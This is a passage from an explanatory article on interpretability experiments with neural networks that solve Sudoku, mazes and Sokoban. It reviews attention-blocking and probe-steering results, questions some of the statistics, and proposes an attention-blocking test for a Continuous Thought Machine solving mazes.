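The extra attention to mistakes is the difference between L-updates and H-updates in average attention per wrong cell, minus the same difference for other cells. For example, if L-updates give each wrong cell 0.040 and each other cell 0.035, while H-updates give them 0.028 and 0.027, the extra attention is (0.040 − 0.028) − (0.035 − 0.027) = 0.004. On mazes, the extra attention was close to zero in every layer, so locality alone accounts for the attention to mistakes.

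On Sudoku, it was close to zero in the first two layers but 0.0025 and 0.0046 in the last two. Attention spread evenly over the grid would give each cell 0.012, so this is a small but real preference for cells that break a rule. Shen and colleagues suggest that finding conflicts is useful in Sudoku because each cell must agree with 20 others, whereas a cell on a maze path only has to connect to its neighbours. The two puzzles also define mistakes differently. A repeated digit is visible in the Sudoku grid, but they identified wrong maze cells by comparing them with the correct solution, which the network doesn't have.

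### Blocking, spreading and confining attention

Shen and colleagues then changed the attention of trained networks without changing their parameters. They used five networks per task, trained from different random starting points, and tested each on 1,000 puzzles. They blocked attention to a cell's neighbourhood (its 20 peers in Sudoku or a 5×5 window in mazes), confined attention to that neighbourhood, confined it to an equal number of random cells, or spread it evenly over the whole sequence.

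These are all the results, in percent, with the standard deviation across the five networks:

| Change to the attention | Sudoku: cells right | Sudoku: solved | Maze: cells right | Maze: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 ± 0.6 | 55.2 ± 1.6 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 71.0 ± 6.3 |
| L spread evenly | 51.2 ± 3.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 87.9 ± 3.8 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| L blocked from neighbourhood | 53.7 ± 6.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
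| L confined to neighbourhood | 64.2 ± 9.9 | 12.8 ± 13.8 | 93.8 ± 1.8 | 1.6 ± 2.3 |
| L confined to random cells | 51.1 ± 8.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 84.6 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| H spread evenly | 78.5 ± 1.4 | 36.9 ± 5.0 | 98.9 ± 0.3 | 67.3 ± 7.8 |
| H blocked from neighbourhood | 59.8 ± 1.6 | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 98.9 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 7.2 |
| H confined to neighbourhood | 81.7 ± 1.5 | 51.2 ± 4.0 | 98.6 ± 0.5 | 55.4 ± 14.0 |
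| L confined to neighbourhood, H spread evenly | 60.4 ± 5.6 | 4.4 ± 6.8 | 92.0 ± 1.5 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| L spread evenly, H confined to neighbourhood | 57.2 ± 1.9 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 87.8 ± 2.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Both spread evenly | 47.3 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 84.3 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The share of correct cells is misleadingly high for mazes, because most cells are easy. With the attention unchanged, 1 percent of cells are wrong, an average of nine per 900-cell maze. Since solved mazes have no wrong cells, the unsolved ones must average about 31. The cell figures are still useful for comparing interventions that leave no puzzles solved.

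On both tasks, the networks solve essentially nothing when their L-updates can't read nearby cells. But losing access to any 20 or so cells might do a lot of damage, so random cells are needed as a control. On mazes, networks whose L-updates could read only the true neighbourhood got 93.8 percent of cells right, compared with 84.6 percent when they could read only the same number of random cells (p < 0.0001), so the location of the cells matters as well as their number.

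On Sudoku, the same comparison gave 64.2 against 51.1 percent, with a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference is large, but it was measured on only five networks, and their results varied a lot. When L-updates could read only the peers, the networks solved 12.8 percent of puzzles on average, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points.

The results for H-updates are harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues left the last H-update of every cycle unchanged because it produces the answer, so an intervention on H changes only one of the two H-updates in a cycle, while an intervention on L changes all four L-updates. This may partly explain why interventions on H generally do less damage.

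H-updates attend more widely than L-updates, but on Sudoku they too depend on a cell's peers. Blocking H-updates from attending to the peers cut the share of solved puzzles from 55.2 to 0.8 percent, while restricting them to the peers left it at 51.2 percent. Spreading their attention evenly lowered it only to 36.9 percent, probably because the peers still received about a quarter of the attention. The attention map correctly shows that H-updates are less local, but calling them "global" would give the wrong idea of which cells they depend on.

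On mazes, H-updates could work without attending to the neighbourhood. Restricting their attention to it lowered the share of solved mazes to 55.4 percent, which Shen and colleagues take as evidence that wider attention helps coordinate the whole route. However, the p-value of 0.033 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, which they used for the Sudoku comparison above, would give about 0.07. By that test, the maze result is weaker than the Sudoku result that missed the threshold.

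They also argue for a division of labour between L-updates and H-updates, based on the two mixed interventions. With attention confined in L-updates and spread in H-updates, the model got 92.0 percent of maze cells right, compared with 87.8 percent for the reverse (p = 0.026). But spreading attention in L-updates alone gives 87.9 percent, so also confining it in H-updates did almost no further damage. The comparison therefore mostly repeats the finding that L-updates need local attention.

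The kind of mistake is more informative. A single wrong digit in an otherwise correct Sudoku clashes with two or three other cells, so three or four cells break a rule. In the unchanged networks, the ratio of rule-breaking cells to wrong digits was only 0.84, which means many wrong digits did not clash with the digits around them. The ratio rose to 1.41 when L-attention was spread evenly, but only to 0.91 when H-attention was. This supports the view that L-updates help keep neighbouring cells consistent.

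### Networks pushed outside their training

A network that fails after an intervention may have lost information it needed, or it may be in a state that never occurred in training. For example, the networks solved only 1.6 percent of mazes when their L-updates were confined to the neighbourhood, although local reading is enough in principle, as the cellular automata in the first section show. Information could also still travel far enough, since each layer can carry it two cells in any direction, a four-layer update can carry it eight, and there are up to 64 L-updates. These networks had learned to use wider attention and failed without it, but a network trained with local attention from the start might do well.

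Shen and colleagues also froze one state while the other continued to update, and the share of solved puzzles fell to zero on both tasks. With $z_L$ frozen, cells in the maze answer decoded from $z_H$ changed 3,600, 900 and 2,700 times per maze in the three networks they tested, averaged over 1,000 mazes. They suggest that the free state may keep finding detours around the frozen one. But these averages are exact multiples of 900, the number of cells in the maze, so the entire grid, walls included, almost certainly switched from one symbol to another four, one and three times, respectively. That looks like the output breaking down rather than a search for another route.

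A gentler intervention replaces each head's attention with its average over many inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that this had the same effect as spreading attention evenly in the models it studied. The two could differ a lot on a grid, because a cell's neighbours are in the same place in every maze. Averaged attention would therefore still be local but would no longer depend on the walls. If Shen and colleagues' networks kept solving mazes with averaged attention, they would need local attention but not attention adapted to the maze.

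A network can also compensate for an intervention. Kang (2026) describes earlier findings that language models contain backup mechanisms that take over when researchers disable the usual one. It also reports cases in which an intervention altered the causal relations it was meant to test. If a network gives the same answer after researchers block some of its attention, that is therefore weak evidence that the network had not been using that attention.

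Results from another kind of intervention seem to contradict the picture of local L-updates and wider H-updates. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) added noise to one cell's vector and measured how much of the resulting change stayed within one step of that cell along the solution path. They tested HRM and TRM, two close relatives of the network above. In TRM, 58 percent of the change stayed within one step after they added noise to the H-state, but only 3.2 percent did after they added it to the L-state, barely more than the 2.6 percent expected by chance.

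Part of the contradiction may come from the measure, which counts the disturbed cell as nearby. If each cell attends a little to all 900 cells, noise in one cell hardly affects the others, so most of the change stays where it started. Wide attention could therefore produce a high score for locality. But this doesn't explain why disturbances of the L-state spread almost evenly along the path. TRM may have learned a different division of labour, or local attention may pass effects on so quickly that they don't stay local. Miyanishi and Morimura warn that local attention doesn't guarantee local causal effects.

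### Changing a plan without touching attention

The clearest demonstration that a network uses its internal route comes from a network without attention. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs for three internal ticks before each move. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works.

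Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. Each probe takes as input only the square's 32 activations in one layer and has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute the plan itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the puzzle instead of the activations. Their predictions usually form connected routes for the player and the boxes when drawn over the grid.

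The routes appear gradually. In Bush and colleagues' examples, several grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and they sometimes change when a route turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, giving the network 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behavior improved over those ticks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a follow-up on this type of network, describes the probed plan as causal but the search in both directions as a qualitative suggestion.

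To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "never" or "from the left", and they added these vectors to the activations $g$ of chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 25 levels for the player's route and 25 for a box's route, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions, which makes 200 of each type. For comparison, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

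| Successful interventions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player takes the long route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box takes the long route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often for the player's route, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points between probes. Some random disturbances are evidently enough to drive the player off the short route. This makes the trained probes' success less impressive, but they still did much better than the random vectors, especially in layer 3.

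Making a network solve the puzzle by a particular other route is stronger evidence than lowering its accuracy, because many kinds of damage can make it fail but few would produce that route. When Bush and colleagues changed a few squares of the plan, the network still avoided walls, pushed the boxes and finished the level. In their examples, the rest of the decoded plan changed to match.

Maze solvers without attention can be steered too. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes a convolutional network that moves a mouse to a piece of cheese. Changing just one of the network's tens of thousands of activations could draw the mouse to a chosen place nearby. This worked reliably in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere. When the researchers swapped in activations from another maze with the cheese at the same coordinates, the mouse behaved roughly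 the same way, so these activations seem to encode where the goal is.

### A test for the path trace

For the Continuous Thought Machine, the corresponding test would block the corridor just ahead of the attention and check whether the network gets those moves wrong:

1. Run the CTM on a maze it solves, and record its attention and its list of moves at every tick.
2. Choose a tick at which attention is partway along the path, and mark the next three locations on the path.
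3. Run the network again from the same tick, with the scores of these locations set to minus infinity in all 16 heads.
4. Do the same with three locations elsewhere in the maze.
5. Compare the moves in both runs with the original ones, at every later tick.

If the network reads the route as its attention travels along it, the first block should disrupt the moves in the marked stretch, and perhaps later ones, but not earlier ones. The second block should have much less effect. If neither block changes the moves, the result is ambiguous, like that of the single deletion in the first section.

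The length of the block matters because the picture doesn't change. After a block of one tick, the network can read the same corridor at the next tick, so the only effect might be that the moves settle a tick later. In a straight corridor, three locations cover about 12 moves, and the attention takes about nine ticks to pass them. Testing blocks of one tick, nine ticks and all remaining ticks would therefore give a more complete answer than testing any one length, although the longest block is also the most likely to put the network in conditions it wasn't trained on.

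Blocking an equal area elsewhere is an imperfect control, because the corridor ahead probably gets much more attention than a random area. Suppose the corridor gets 0.60, the current location 0.30, and the rest of the maze 0.10. Blocking the corridor raises the current location to 0.75 and the rest to 0.25, which drastically changes the information the network receives. Blocking an area with a weight of 0.02 changes almost nothing, whether or not the network depends on that area. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), which studies transformers that predict cellular automata, uses an equal number of random cells from the same time step as a control. For the CTM, a second control should also match the amount of attention, for example by blocking the stretch of path that the attention has just passed, if that stretch still gets enough.

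Even then, blocking a location shifts its attention to other locations. *Continuous Memory Machines* contains an extreme case in its memory transformer, which is separate from the part of the network that looks at the maze. The memory transformer has an extra token whose value is always zero, and on mazes the short-term memory gives it all of its attention. The token contributes nothing to the output, but blocking it would force the network to read from other tokens and could change its answer. In the CTM, a researcher can avoid this problem by leaving the attention weights unchanged and replacing the values at the marked locations, for example with their average over many mazes.

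The values also allow a test closer to the one in Sokoban. It would use two mazes that are identical except for a few walls, so that the path turns left at a junction in one and right in the other. An experimenter would run the CTM on the first maze and, when its averaged attention reaches the junction, substitute the values from the second maze in the area that differs. If the moves from there on switch to the second route, they depended on the values the network received from that place at that time. If the substitution had only disrupted the network, it would be unlikely to output the second route. The substitution could also start before the averaged attention reaches the junction. If only the earlier substitution changed the route, the network would have selected its branch before the averaged attention got there.

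The test needs several trained networks as well as many mazes. The 37.4 percent success rate of the small CTMs in *Continuous Memory Machines* is an average over three networks that differed only in their random starting points. The standard deviation was 38.7 points, so at least one network solved about 60 percent or more of its mazes and at least one solved about 15 percent or less. Comparing the test's results across these networks would show whether attention matters more in networks that solve mazes well.

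Nobody appears to have published any version of this test. Darlow and colleagues don't report blocking the attention in mazes, and Hannagan's interventions were on CTMs that classify images. *Continuous Memory Machines* (October 2026) compares networks with different components on mazes but doesn't intervene on their attention to the maze.
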